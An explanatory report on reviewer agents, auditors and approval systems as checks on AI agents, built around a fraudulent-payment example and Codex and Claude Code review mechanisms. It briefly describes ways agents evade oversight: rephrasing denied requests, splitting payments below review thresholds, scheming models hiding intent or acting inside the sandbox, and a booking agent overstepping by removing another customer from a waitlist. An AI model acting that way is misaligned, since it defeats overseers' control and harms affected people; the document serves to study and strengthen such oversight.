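# Independent reviewer agents and external auditors as checks on AI decisions

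## Two kinds of check on AI decisions, and what each needs in order to work

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it do things such as read an invoice, edit a supplier's record, run a program or send a payment. When an organisation lets an agent make sensitive decisions without a person approving each one, it can require checks by another AI agent or an outside auditor. The reviewing agent judges a decision before it takes effect, while the auditor examines the agent, its records and the company behind it. Companies have long placed similar checks on their employees.

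Suppose a company uses an AI agent to manage its suppliers. The agent reads an email that seems to come from a longtime supplier but was written by a fraudster. It then changes the bank details on that supplier's record and pays 400,000 pounds into the new account. The company's agent is the *acting agent* because it made the decision and carried it out.

The company could place a *reviewer agent* between the decision and the bank. This separate AI agent receives the proposed payment and whatever evidence the company passes to it (the email, the supplier's payment history, the time the account number changed), then approves the payment, rejects it or comments on it. A good reviewer would notice that the account number changed an hour before an unusually large payment, and that nobody phoned the supplier to confirm the change. It can object before the money leaves the company's account. *Auto-review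 of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a working reviewer of this kind, which OpenAI runs alongside its coding agent Codex.

An *external auditor*, a person or firm from outside the company, would instead check, months later, whether the company properly controls changes to suppliers' bank details. Suppose the company's rule is that someone must phone the supplier on a number already on file before any new account is used. The auditor reads the rule, samples forty changes from the past year, and looks for evidence of a call in each. If the calls are missing, the auditor reports a weak control, whether or not the sample includes the fraudulent change.

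The two checks differ in when they happen. *Federal Internal Control Standards*, the US Government Accountability Office's internal control rules for federal agencies, distinguishes preventive controls, which act before something goes wrong, from detective controls, which find and correct it afterwards. Managers should consider preventive controls first, because they are generally more cost-effective and work well against fraud and improper payments. The value of a detective control depends on how quickly the problem is corrected. The company's bank may still recall the 400,000 pounds if the company finds the forged email the same afternoon, but if an auditor finds it in the spring, the company can at best prevent the next such loss.

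They also differ in what they examine, regardless of timing. A company can review a single payment after it has been sent, or audit a whole model before putting it to work. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) divides audits of an AI developer into three levels. A model-level audit tests how the model behaves, for example by sending the purchasing agent a few hundred forged emails. A system-level audit tests what surrounds the model, such as its access rights and logs. A governance-level audit examines who may authorise the system, who hears about problems and who can override whom. Model-level results go out of date fastest because models and the tricks that fool them keep changing, while lines of authority change slowly. None of these audits determines whether a particular payment should be made.

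### The company practices behind the idea

The oldest of these practices is separation of duties. GAO asks managers to divide the work of authorising a transaction, recording it, reviewing it and handling the money among different people, so that no one person controls all of it. The purchasing agent breaks this rule because it both edits the supplier's record and releases the payment, jobs that a cautious finance department would give to different clerks.

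Two-person approval is stricter, because the action cannot go ahead until two authorised people have agreed to it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes it in its *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* as "dual authorization", a way to reduce the threat from insiders. NIST says organisations should consider rotating the approvers, in case a pair starts to collude, and should think about the risk of waiting for a second approval when public safety needs an immediate response.

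Internal audit is a unit inside the organisation that checks whether controls of this kind exist and work. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Glossary Comparison* (2024) defines independence as freedom from conditions that may impair the unit's ability to do its job without bias. In practice, this depends heavily on whom the auditors report to, which is the board rather than the managers they check. Gomez and colleagues point out that the role is also designed to have unrestricted access to internal information, which most outside checkers lack.

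External auditors have less of that access, but they are further removed from the organisation. For companies listed in the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) writes the auditors' rules. Under PCAOB's *AS 2201 ARM Amendment*, an auditor of internal control over financial reporting seeks "reasonable assurance" that the control was effective, which is a high standard but not a guarantee. The auditor tests both the control's design and its operation. A control is well designed if it would stop the fault when people follow it, and it operates well if they do follow it. The telephone rule could be well designed but not followed, so the auditor in the example looks for evidence of the calls.

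All four practices depend on a second person bringing a separate judgement. Their known weakness is collusion. GAO concedes that separating duties cannot guarantee that managers won't override controls, because two employees may act together. Software agents can also undermine the check without colluding, since two agents with separate credentials and separate roles in the organisation can still make the same mistake for the same reason.

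### Base models and model families

To build one of these systems, a developer first trains a neural network to predict text, using an enormous body of writing and code. The result is a *base model*, which takes a great deal of computing power to produce. The developer then trains the base model further to follow instructions, use tools and decline certain requests, and often releases several versions that differ in size or release date. A *model family* is a set of models from one developer that share a base model or most of their training.

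A company that buys a purchasing agent and a payment reviewer as two products may be running one model twice, with different instructions. If training left that model too trusting of a polite email on a supplier's letterhead, both agents probably have that flaw. *Shared training* means overlap in the base model, the data or the training methods behind two systems. It comes in degrees, and even models from different developers can share some of it, since their training data may overlap.

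*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) defines "substrate" broadly, as all the technical components whose failures a system inherits: the model and its training, the connectors through which it reads data, the filters that screen its inputs and outputs, and the machines that host it. Two agents from rival vendors can still share a connector. If that connector cuts off long emails after the first page, neither agent sees an odd sentence on the second page, however differently their developers trained them.

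### From finding a fault to stopping it

Financial auditing offers a useful definition of a good check. In 1981, the accounting researcher Linda DeAngelo defined audit quality as the "market assessed joint probability" that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it (quoted in Simunic and Stein, 1986, *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*). The probability is "market assessed" because investors rarely see the audit work itself and have to judge the auditor from outside. *Measuring Audit Quality*, by Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, lists this as one of the two most cited definitions. The other, from DeFond and Zhang in 2014, equates higher audit quality with greater assurance of high-quality financial reporting, but doesn't break that goal into steps.

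DeAngelo's definition is valuable because it separates discovering a breach from reporting it. Audit quality is the chance of discovery multiplied by the chance of reporting what has been discovered, so an auditor who finds 70 per cent of breaches and reports half of those has a quality of 0.35. Training that auditor in forensic accounting would do little about the discovered breaches that go unreported, which more likely have to do with who pays the fee.

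For an AI decision two more factors matter, one at each end. The fault has to reach the reviewer in the first place, and the report has to change something. These additions are not DeAngelo's, but they follow the same logic:

share of faults stopped = reach × catch × report × effect

*Reach* is the share of the acting agent's faulty decisions that go to the reviewer. *Catch* is the chance that the reviewer recognises a fault the acting agent missed. *Report* is the chance that it reports the fault, and *effect* is the chance that the outcome then changes. The four can be multiplied even if they are not independent, as long as each is measured only over the faults for which the previous step succeeded. For instance, "report" is a fraction of the faults caught, not of all faults.

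Suppose the purchasing agent lets through 100 fraudulent payments, and the four factors are 0.8, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9. Twenty payments never reach the reviewer, perhaps because they fall below the company's threshold for review. The reviewer recognises 40 of the remaining 80 as fraudulent. It reports 36 of these and approves the other four, despite recording a doubt about each in its working notes. A manager in a hurry overrides a few of the 36 objections, so the check stops about 32 of the original 100 payments.

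0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.32

None of the factors looks alarming on its own, yet two thirds of the fraudulent payments go out. The product can never exceed its smallest factor, and improving one factor helps only up to the limit that the others set. With the other three factors unchanged, a reviewer that recognised every fault put in front of it would raise the product to 0.65, and 35 of the 100 payments would still go out. A reviewer that caught only one fault in ten would lower the product to about 0.06.

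The same chain applies to the external auditor, but there the "fault" is a weak control rather than a single bad payment, so the two results are not directly comparable.

| Factor | Reviewer agent judging the payment | External auditor testing the control |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | The company routes the payment to the reviewer | The audit covers supplier records, and the records still exist |
| Catch | The reviewer recognises a forgery that fooled the acting agent | The auditor's tests expose the missing telephone calls |
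| Report | The reviewer objects instead of approving with a private doubt | The auditor states the weakness, even to a client who pays the fee |
| Effect | The payment stops | The company repairs the control before the next forged email |

The second factor, the reviewer's catch rate on faults the acting agent has *already* missed, is the easiest to misjudge, because a reviewer can do well on faults in general and still catch few of these. Suppose an acting agent receives 1,000 forged requests, refuses the 900 clumsy ones and falls for the 100 good ones. A reviewer from the same family might recognise the same 900 and only 5 of the 100. It would score 90.5 per cent on the whole set but catch only 5 per cent of the forgeries the acting agent missed. *Error correlation* is the degree to which two systems miss the same faults more often than chance would predict, and it largely determines how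 useful a second reviewer is.

Ghanem and Al-Bander make a similar calculation, also for a purchasing agent; one of the faults they consider is a duplicate invoice with altered payee details. They multiply the chance that an auditor reports a fault by the chance of catching it given that the agent missed it, and then by a gate that equals one if the available records could reveal the fault and zero if they could not. For an internal audit team that relies on a second agent from the same model family, they set the reporting chance at 0.6 and get a catch rate of 9.9 per cent, so the team would report about 5.9 per cent of such faults. They assumed the inputs rather than measuring them, and the result ranges from 2.0 to 15.7 per cent across the inputs they consider plausible. The estimate is therefore poor evidence about any real audit team, but it shows how much one small term can shrink the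 product. It also covers only reporting, and any reports that failed to change the outcome would lower the figure further.

### Misses and false alarms

A reviewer can let a fault through (a *miss*) or reject a sound decision (a *false alarm*). The four-factor chain counts only misses, so a reviewer that rejected every payment would score 1.0 for catch and stop all of the company's purchasing. Ghanem and Al-Bander note the same gap in their own formula, and ask that any measured detection rate be reported with the false alarm rate.

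False alarms matter most when faults are rare. Say the company makes 10,000 payments in a year, 20 of them fraudulent, and sends them all to a reviewer that catches half the frauds and wrongly rejects 2 per cent of the sound payments. The finance team receives 10 genuine warnings and about 200 false ones, so about one warning in 21 is genuine. People who have dismissed twenty false warnings tend not to read the next one closely.

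OpenAI faced this problem when it trained an agent to review its engineers' code. Its developers accepted a modest loss in the share of faults the reviewer finds because they reasoned that people will bypass a system that is slow or noisy. The chain shows why this can be a good trade. Suppose the company with the purchasing agent makes its reviewer more suspicious, and catch rises from 0.5 to 0.7, but the extra noise leads managers to override half of all objections, and effect falls from 0.9 to 0.5. The share of fraudulent payments stopped then falls from 0.32 to 0.25.

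## Which decisions go to a reviewer, and what its objection can do

A reviewer can only stop the decisions that reach it. A busy purchasing agent takes thousands of steps a day, most of them trivial (opening an email, looking up a price), and few companies will pay to review every one. Someone therefore has to choose which steps need a second opinion, and whether an objection blocks the decision or only adds a comment to it.

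### Who asks for a second reviewer, and for which decisions

The clearest official recommendation for a checking agent is in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which advises organisations to run a second agent that checks new tasks against policy before the first agent carries them out. CISA (2026), the US civilian cybersecurity agency, released the guidance in May with the National Security Agency and cyber agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand.

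The agencies recommend that several agents agree on an action with moderate stakes, and that for high stakes a person approve it as well. Operators should judge the stakes by how much harm the action could do, how likely that harm is, and whether anyone could reverse it. Examples of harmful errors include resetting a system, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. The agencies don't require the agents to run on different models, so three copies of one model would satisfy the recommendation that agents agree.

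Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, instead suggests human approval in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) for high-stakes actions, such as final decisions in healthcare or law, and for irreversible ones, which include making payments and sending messages. It also suggests approval for unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median, and at any limit that users set for themselves. Agents may monitor other agents, but only as a supplement to human approval. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the regulator revised the framework in May, adding practices and case studies on multi-agent systems and over-trust in automation. For Australian government bodies, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum* likewise calls for human intervention in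 irreversible or high-risk actions and for documented escalation routes. It doesn't mention a reviewer agent.

The European Union has a much narrower rule that will be legally binding. Article 14(5) of the AI Act covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a camera against a database. According to the text reproduced by Blue Note Logic, which sells compliance software, an organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The decision is sensitive because a false match can lead to an innocent person's arrest. Yet EU or national lawmakers can waive the second check for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, and police and border forces are among the most likely users. Lawmakers have postponed the start date for this group of high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December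 2027, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, offers the most detailed method for sorting decisions. The setting is software security, where AI models now write code, defend it and attack it to find flaws. Five properties of an action determine how much freedom the agent gets:

- consequence, or how bad a mistake would be
- reversibility, which Ghanem treats as the most important because a mistake that someone can undo is only a cost
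- time-criticality, or whether a competent person could review the action before it's too late
- verifiability, or whether a check exists that doesn't depend on the acting model
- adversarial exposure, or whether an attacker can shape what the agent sees.

An agent may act alone only if the action is harmless, quick to undo, independently checkable and out of attackers' reach, such as removing duplicate security alerts. If an action is urgent and either reversible or checkable, such as blocking a suspicious internet address for an hour, the agent may take it within limits that a person set in advance. A supervisor can veto these actions in real time and audits a sample of them later. Each severe or irreversible action needs its own approval. The agent may only advise when no independent check exists and the stakes or the exposure to attackers are high.

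The purchasing agent's 400,000-pound payment scores poorly on this scale because the loss would be large, the bank may not recover the money, and the fraudster wrote the email the agent relied on. If the company has no independent way to confirm the new account number, the agent should only advise. A call to the phone number already on file would provide that confirmation, and the agent could then prepare the payment for a person to approve.

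Ghanem would let a reviewer agent supply that check instead, provided it is built on different components from the acting agent and someone has measured how often the two fail together. A reviewer built on the same components adds nothing to verifiability, however many copies the company runs. People keep the veto and the power to halt the whole system. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite earlier work for the stronger position that only a reviewer with both different components and the authority to veto reliably stops the agents from failing together. Neither position is based on an experiment with vetoes. Under Ghanem's scheme, each organisation also decides what counts as "high" or "low", so two companies could reach different answers about the same payment.

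### One request through Codex Auto-review

OpenAI has documented its reviewer in enough detail for readers to follow a single decision from start to finish. Codex, the acting agent, writes and runs software on the user's computer. It works in a *sandbox*, a set of limits that the computer enforces. By default, Codex can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run local commands, but it can't use the internet or change files elsewhere.

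When Codex needs to download software, the sandbox blocks the connection, so Codex has to request approval. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists other triggers, including edits outside the permitted folders, certain actions in connected apps and visits to a new website. Actions that stay within the limits get no review.

In manual mode, the request would interrupt the user. With Auto-review on, it goes to a separate Codex agent whose only job is to decide whether that action should run. OpenAI split the roles because an agent trained to finish tasks may treat an approval step as an obstacle. The reviewer comes from the same developer as the agent it checks. In April 2026 it ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting, although Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at recognising risks and what the user wanted.

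The reviewer gets the exact request and a shortened transcript with the user's messages, Codex's updates and the relevant tool results, but not Codex's private reasoning. It can run read-only commands to fill in missing facts, but rarely does. It may approve a risky-looking action if the user explicitly asked for it.

If the reviewer approves, the download starts. If it denies the request, Codex receives the reasons and an instruction not to seek the same result through a workaround. Codex may then continue only if it finds a materially safer route. Otherwise it must stop and ask the user. The software interrupts the work after three denials in a row, or ten among the last fifty reviews in the same turn. Without a limit like this, an agent could keep rephrasing a bad request until one version was approved.

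The user can overrule a denial, but only for one retry of that exact action. The retry goes back to the reviewer, which sees the user's approval and can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. Companies can write part of this policy, and their version takes precedence over an employee's. This veto is unusually strong, but a user can avoid it by switching Codex to "Full Access" mode, where the sandbox no longer blocks anything, so the reviewer has nothing to review.

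### What seven denials can mean

Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from Codex's use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer examined the other 720, approving 713 and denying 7. Codex found a safer path after 4 of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other 3. In manual mode, all 720 requests would have interrupted someone.

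In a separate sample from March 2026, the reviewer approved 99.1 per cent of real requests that users had approved. OpenAI uses this figure to measure convenience. It shows that the reviewer rarely blocks requests that users would allow, but not that the actions it approved were safe, because users can approve harmful actions too.

Dangerous cases are rare in OpenAI's own traffic, so the company used synthetic ones to measure safety. The reviewer denied 90.3 per cent of those in which an overeager agent went too far, for example by sending data somewhere the user hadn't intended or by weakening a security setting. In prompt injection cases, where an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, it denied 99.3 per cent of attempts to run an outsider's code, steal secrets or upload data. That rate fell to 90.2 per cent when the team included destructive deletions and data tampering,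 though the team considered most of those misses too minor to block.

The snapshot doesn't give the number of harmful actions among the 720. Suppose there was exactly one, and the reviewer's 90.3 per cent catch rate held outside the laboratory. On average it would then make 0.9 correct denials. Since it made seven in all, about one denial in eight would be correct:

0.903 ÷ 7 ≈ 0.13

If five of the 720 actions were harmful, the reviewer would catch about 4.5 of them, and nearly two-thirds of its seven denials would be correct. The two cases differ only in the *base rate*, the share of harmful actions among those reviewed, which OpenAI didn't report.

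Even one correct denial in eight is reasonable here, because a false denial only makes Codex find another route or the user answer a question, while a correct one might keep a company's passwords off the internet. That rate would be much harder to defend if every denial delayed a patient's treatment.

Both calculations leave out the 9,280 actions that nobody reviewed. If one harmful action were among those and another among the 720 reviewed, reach would be 0.5, and the reviewer would stop at most about 45 per cent of the harm.

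This matters most for *scheming*, in which a model strategically hides what it is trying to do. OpenAI says Auto-review does not protect against it. A scheming model could write a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where it doesn't need to make a request. Trębacz and colleagues say such risks call for other methods, such as monitoring a model's written reasoning. In their own tests, human and AI attackers also misled the reviewer into approving commands it should have denied, and these attacks did not require Codex itself to scheme.

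### How a decision slips past the trigger

A money threshold is the simplest trigger for reviewing a purchasing agent's payments, and among the easiest to evade. Say the company sends every payment of 10,000 pounds or more to its reviewer. A fraudster who knows this can send 41 invoices for a little under 9,800 pounds each, and the agent will pay out 400,000 pounds without review. The agent could cause the same problem on its own if it found that small payments clear faster and began splitting large ones.

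The company could add up all payments to one supplier over a month and review them all once the total passes 10,000 pounds. That would catch the 41 invoices, unless the fraudster sent each one in the name of a different supplier. A change of bank details would be a better trigger, because this fraud can't work without one, whatever the size of the payments.

Reviewing the change also solves a timing problem. A reviewer brought in only at the payment stage sees a supplier record that already contains the new account number. The account on the payment matches the one on file, so everything looks normal unless the company also passes on the record's history.

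Codex users can exempt commands from review by listing how the commands begin. Each exemption reduces interruptions but also the number of commands reviewed, and users notice only the interruptions. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had exempted everything that starts with "python". Python is a general-purpose programming language, so this exemption lets Codex run almost any program outside the sandbox. OpenAI's documentation warns against such broad rules but recommends narrow ones to reduce the number of trivial reviews.

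An agent's actions can all be permitted and still lead to harm later. For example, Codex could leave a dangerous script in a folder it is allowed to edit, and a colleague could run the script the next day with full permissions. A reviewer that checks only actions crossing the sandbox boundary would never see the script.

The amount of money at stake can also be the wrong basis for choosing which decisions to review. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that a user had asked to book classes at an Australian gym. The agent altered the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user hadn't approved the removal, and the agent couldn't undo it. A rule requiring review of irreversible changes to other people's records would have helped, but no payment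 threshold would have, because the sum at stake was trivial.

The acting agent shouldn't choose which actions need review. The six cyber agencies leave that choice to the system's designers or operators, and the sandbox illustrates why. Codex has to request approval, but if it doesn't, the computer still blocks the action. An agent that is only instructed to ask before doing anything risky has to recognise the risk first, and a forged email works because the agent fails to recognise it.

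### From advice to veto

When the reviewer finds a problem, its influence depends on the powers the company gave it. Here is how the main ones apply to the suspicious payment.

| Power | What the reviewer can do | How the fault can still get through, or what the power costs |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Attach a warning to the payment | The money leaves before anyone reads the warning |
| Delay | Hold the payment for a day | The day passes and nobody phones the supplier |
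| Veto | Block the payment | A manager overrides the block, or a false alarm leaves an honest supplier unpaid |
| Escalate | Send the decision to a manager | The manager approves it out of habit |
| Disclose | Tell the bank or the board's audit committee | The money has already gone, and the bank can't recall it |

Advice and a veto differ mainly in what happens when nobody responds. If a reviewer objects to a payment and is ignored, the payment still goes through when the reviewer can only advise, but a veto blocks it. A delay blocks the payment until the delay expires. Disclosure can't stop a payment that has already been made, but it is the only one of these powers that works when the manager who receives the objections is part of the fraud.

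Real systems mix these powers. Codex's reviewer can veto an action, but Codex itself must turn to the user if it finds no safer path. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a similar arrangement for the company's coding agent, in which an automated classifier blocks risky actions and the user eventually gets a prompt if Claude keeps attempting them.

A company could go beyond a veto and let the reviewer replace the acting agent's decision with its own. In *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, Ali (2026) tested how risky this is. Each of 96 tasks offered seven policy options. The right choice was the one with the best overall result among those that stayed within a fixed limit protecting one party. A reviewer model saw the task and a proposed answer, then recommended an option. Ali applied two rules to each recommendation. Under the broad rule, the recommendation became the decision. Under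 the narrow rule, it took effect only if the reviewer supplied a record showing that the proposal broke the limit and the replacement didn't, and an ordinary program confirmed the record against the task's data.

Under the broad rule, both models tested, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, replaced correct original proposals with worse ones in 85 of 96 cases. Under the narrow rule, they kept all 96 correct proposals and were just as good at replacing proposals that broke the limit with the best answer.

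The narrow rule also had a drawback, which appeared in a second set of tasks about choosing public projects. Some proposals there met every requirement but weren't the best available. The narrow rule didn't let the reviewer intervene in these cases, and the share that ended at the best option was 51 percentage points lower for Qwen and 87.5 points lower for Mistral than under the broad rule. As Ali points out, the direction of both effects follows from the rules. The experiment contributes estimates of their size, but these come from two small models on artificial tasks, and a stronger reviewer would probably spoil fewer good decisions.

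Ali then let the reviewers choose explicitly whether to keep the proposal, replace it or escalate. Qwen became cautious and kept all 48 correct proposals, but it also kept 19 of the 48 proposals that broke the limit. Mistral replaced all 48 correct ones. Neither model escalated in any of the 288 reviews. A company that relies on its reviewer to escalate doubtful cases should test whether it does.

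Auditing in the United States gives a reviewer a veto on limited grounds. Under the PCAOB's standard AS 1220, *Engagement Quality Review*, a senior auditor from outside the audit team must review each audit of a listed company. The audit firm can't let the client use its report until this *engagement quality reviewer* approves. The reviewer examines the team's most important judgements and the documents behind them, and can't approve the report if the team gathered too little evidence, reached the wrong overall conclusion or wrote an unsuitable report, or if the firm isn't independent of its client. The reviewer doesn't take over the audit. To keep the reviewer at some distance from the team's work, the standard generally bars anyone who led either of the client's previous two audits from the role.

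A payment reviewer could work the same way. It could block a payment only on a stated ground, such as an unconfirmed change of bank details, and could not edit the payment. Auditing also shows the limits of a veto. The reviewer usually belongs to the same firm as the audit team, and approval is often the last step before a filing deadline, when an objection is most unwelcome. PCAOB inspectors regularly find that engagement quality reviewers approved audits with serious gaps in their evidence.

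### How people treat frequent requests for approval

Escalating a decision to a person works only if that person reads the request. Claude Code originally asked its users before it ran commands or changed files, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people gradually stop paying attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97 per cent of these prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, and a careful user would approve them too, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness.

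A test with commands known to be dangerous gives stronger evidence. According to the software vendor Hyrax's summary of Anthropic's results, human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6 per cent), while the automated classifier blocked 937 of them (89 per cent). The testers blocked about 17 per cent early in a session but only about 5 per cent once they had answered fifty or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Anthropic published the comparison to explain why it was making the classifier the default, so it had an interest in the outcome, but a gap this large would remain even if the test were considerably biased. The testers' rate was poor even early in a session, so fatigue can't fully explain why they missed so many commands. Many of them may not have understood what the commands would do.

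Users of Anthropic's Claude Code reject 39 per cent of the plans it proposes, but only 3 per cent of its individual approval prompts. Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully and click through prompts by reflex. This is plausible, although users may reject a plan to improve it rather than because it is unsafe. If the inference is right, a purchasing manager would review new suppliers more carefully by approving a month's list in one sitting than by answering forty separate prompts.

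Older research on automation supports this. Ghanem cites Parasuraman and Manzey, who found that people supervising a usually reliable system stop checking it properly, that experts do this as much as novices, and that training doesn't prevent the problem. Attention recovered when the system's reliability varied. A company can apply this by planting known faults among the requests and counting how many its managers catch. If a manager never rejects a request from an agent known to make mistakes, that manager isn't reviewing the requests.

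It also matters when reviewers see the AI's answer. Ghanem points to experiments by Buçinca and colleagues in which people relied less on an AI system's answer if they had to form their own judgement before seeing it. Under the EU's rule for biometric matches, two officers who both start from a match shown on screen may confirm the same mistake, even if they work separately.

IMDA recommends short, clear approval requests instead of long logs, and regular audits of the approvers' performance. Ghanem would also ask people for approval less often. Ghanem predicts that, at high volume, a team that sets firm limits and then audits a sample of the agent's actions will catch more faults than a team that approves every action in advance. No one has yet tested this prediction directly, and it applies only to actions the company can reverse, because a sample audit a week later can't recover a lost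 400,000 pounds.

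## Requiring a reviewer to dissent

If a payment reviewer has a veto but approves almost everything, the company might order the reviewer to object, for instance by giving three reasons against every payment or by arguing that each new bank account belongs to a fraudster. People call this playing *devil's advocate*, after the Catholic official who argued against candidates for sainthood. The order will produce objections, but it is harder to know whether it will stop more bad payments.

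### Why a reviewer objects

A reviewer might object to the 400,000-pound payment for several reasons, and a manager should read the objection differently in each case.

| Reviewer | Why it objects | What the objection tells a manager |
|---|---|---|
| Free to object | It judged the payment and found it suspicious | As much as its judgement is worth |
| Assigned to object | Its instructions require an objection | Nothing, unless the reasons hold up |
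| Genuine dissenter | It reached a different conclusion from the evidence | The evidence supports more than one reading |
| Rewarded for finding faults | It gains from each fault it finds | Little, unless someone confirms faults before rewarding them |

A reviewer that is free to object is a genuine dissenter whenever it disagrees. An assigned objector may also disagree, but nobody can tell from its objection alone, because it would have objected anyway.

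Rewarding the reviewer gives it a reason to look harder without forcing it to object. With an AI system, the developer applies the reward during training. If every objection earned points, the model would learn to object to everything. Awarding points only for confirmed faults and penalizing false alarms avoids this problem, but then someone has to know which decisions were faulty.

Leni, a company that sells an AI business analyst, has that knowledge for spreadsheets, because a program can recalculate every cell. It trained a small model, partly with rewards from a checking program, to compare the recalculated values with what the user had asked for. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) reports that this model's checks rescued 6 of 400 tasks, compared with 2 when the model that made the spreadsheet checked its own work. These counts are very small, and Leni was testing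 its own product. The difference could also come entirely from using a different model rather than from the special training.

### The argument for assigned dissent

The case for ordering a reviewer to object rests on four premises:

1. Reviewers approve faulty decisions that they could have caught by looking for reasons against them.
2. An instruction to object makes a reviewer raise objections it would otherwise not raise.
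3. Those objections are stronger against faulty decisions than against sound ones.
4. Whoever acts on the objections repairs more decisions than they spoil.

Experiments with human groups support the premise about easy approval. Psychologists often use a *hidden profile* task, in which each member holds only part of the information and the group can find the best option only by pooling it. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues gave 135 three-person groups a hiring case of this kind in *Group decision making in hidden profile situations* (2006). Groups whose members all began with the same wrong favourite hardly ever found the best candidate, because their initial agreement kept them from using the information they held between them. Groups that began divided found the best candidate more often.

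### Devil's advocates in human groups

Management researchers tested whether staging a disagreement could give a group the same benefit. In 1986, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared three ways of settling a business strategy case. Consensus groups talked until they agreed. In devil's advocacy, half the group proposed a plan and the other half attacked it. In dialectical inquiry, the two halves prepared opposing plans and then debated them. Both kinds of staged conflict led to better recommendations than consensus.

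Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, looked for the reason. Groups that used either kind of conflict produced better recommendations than their members' individual average, but consensus groups didn't. Conflict seems to have helped groups use what their members already knew. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, repeated the comparison with middle managers and again found that groups using conflict made better decisions, although the managers accepted them less readily.

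Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of the early experiments found that devil's advocacy worked better than relying on unchallenged expert advice. Valacich and Schwenk's *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* later gave a similar summary of more than twenty years of research on both techniques. But these experiments compare assigned dissent with little or no dissent, so they can't show whether an assigned objector is as good as a person who really disagrees.

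The psychologist Charlan Nemeth compared sincere dissent with assigned dissent. *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) gives her account of the design. Each participant discussed compensation for an injury with what seemed to be three other people, whose arguments the experimenters had written in advance. Two agreed with the participant that the compensation should be low. In the dissent conditions, the third argued for a high sum, either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were identical in both cases. Participants then listed their thoughts, and those who had faced the devil's advocate mostly thought of more support for their original view.

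One possible explanation was that nobody knew what the devil's advocate really believed. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) therefore compared sincere dissent with three kinds of devil's advocate: one who really held the assigned position, one who held the opposite view, and one whose view was unknown. This time they measured the number and quality of the solutions people proposed, and sincere dissent produced better results than any of the three. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says this is because people can't really argue with someone who is pretending.

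In a 2002 study of 201 employees and managers, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey measured how much groups of three looked for information that supported the option they already preferred. Real disagreement within the group again worked better than a devil's advocate at reducing this bias, partly because it made people less confident.

How much of this applies to a reviewer agent depends on who reads its objection. Nemeth's participants reacted differently to identical arguments because of what they believed about the speaker, so a manager who knows that the reviewer objects to every payment will probably discount what it writes, though another AI agent might not. Participants in these experiments never had to verify a decision that was simply right or wrong, such as a judgment that a bank account belonged to a supplier.

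### AI devil's advocates in meetings

An AI system might suit the role of dissenter better than a person. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) points out that people often argue weakly for positions they don't hold. An AI can also take the unpopular side without risking friendships. The same paper cites an earlier experiment by Chiang and colleagues in which an AI devil's advocate could improve groups' risk predictions under the right conditions.

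*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging recent trial. It put 414 strangers into 138 groups of three, and each group had to choose the best of three job candidates over text chat. An AI facilitator, which wasn't given the right answer, summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued for an alternative when the group seemed to agree too soon. Without the facilitator, 15 of 46 groups chose the right candidate unanimously (32.6 per cent). With it, 26 of 46 did so (56.5 per cent), both when the AI wrote to the whole group and when it wrote privately to each member.

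That is a large gain, but it is unclear how much of it came from dissent, because every assisted group had all three kinds of help available. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025) reports a larger trial, with 1,475 people in 281 groups, in which an AI facilitator got people to share more information but had no significant effect on their final decisions. The later trial might have succeeded because of the devil's advocate, the newer model or the different task.

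Other trials mostly measured how people felt. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) studied 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". When the AI raised its own counterarguments, the atmosphere was more relaxed and people were more satisfied. In another condition, the junior could also privately send the AI an objection, which it reworded and posted as its own. Juniors then participated more but felt less safe. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), juniors felt less alone when an AI also disagreed with the seniors, but some doubted that it changed the outcome enough to justify the effort.

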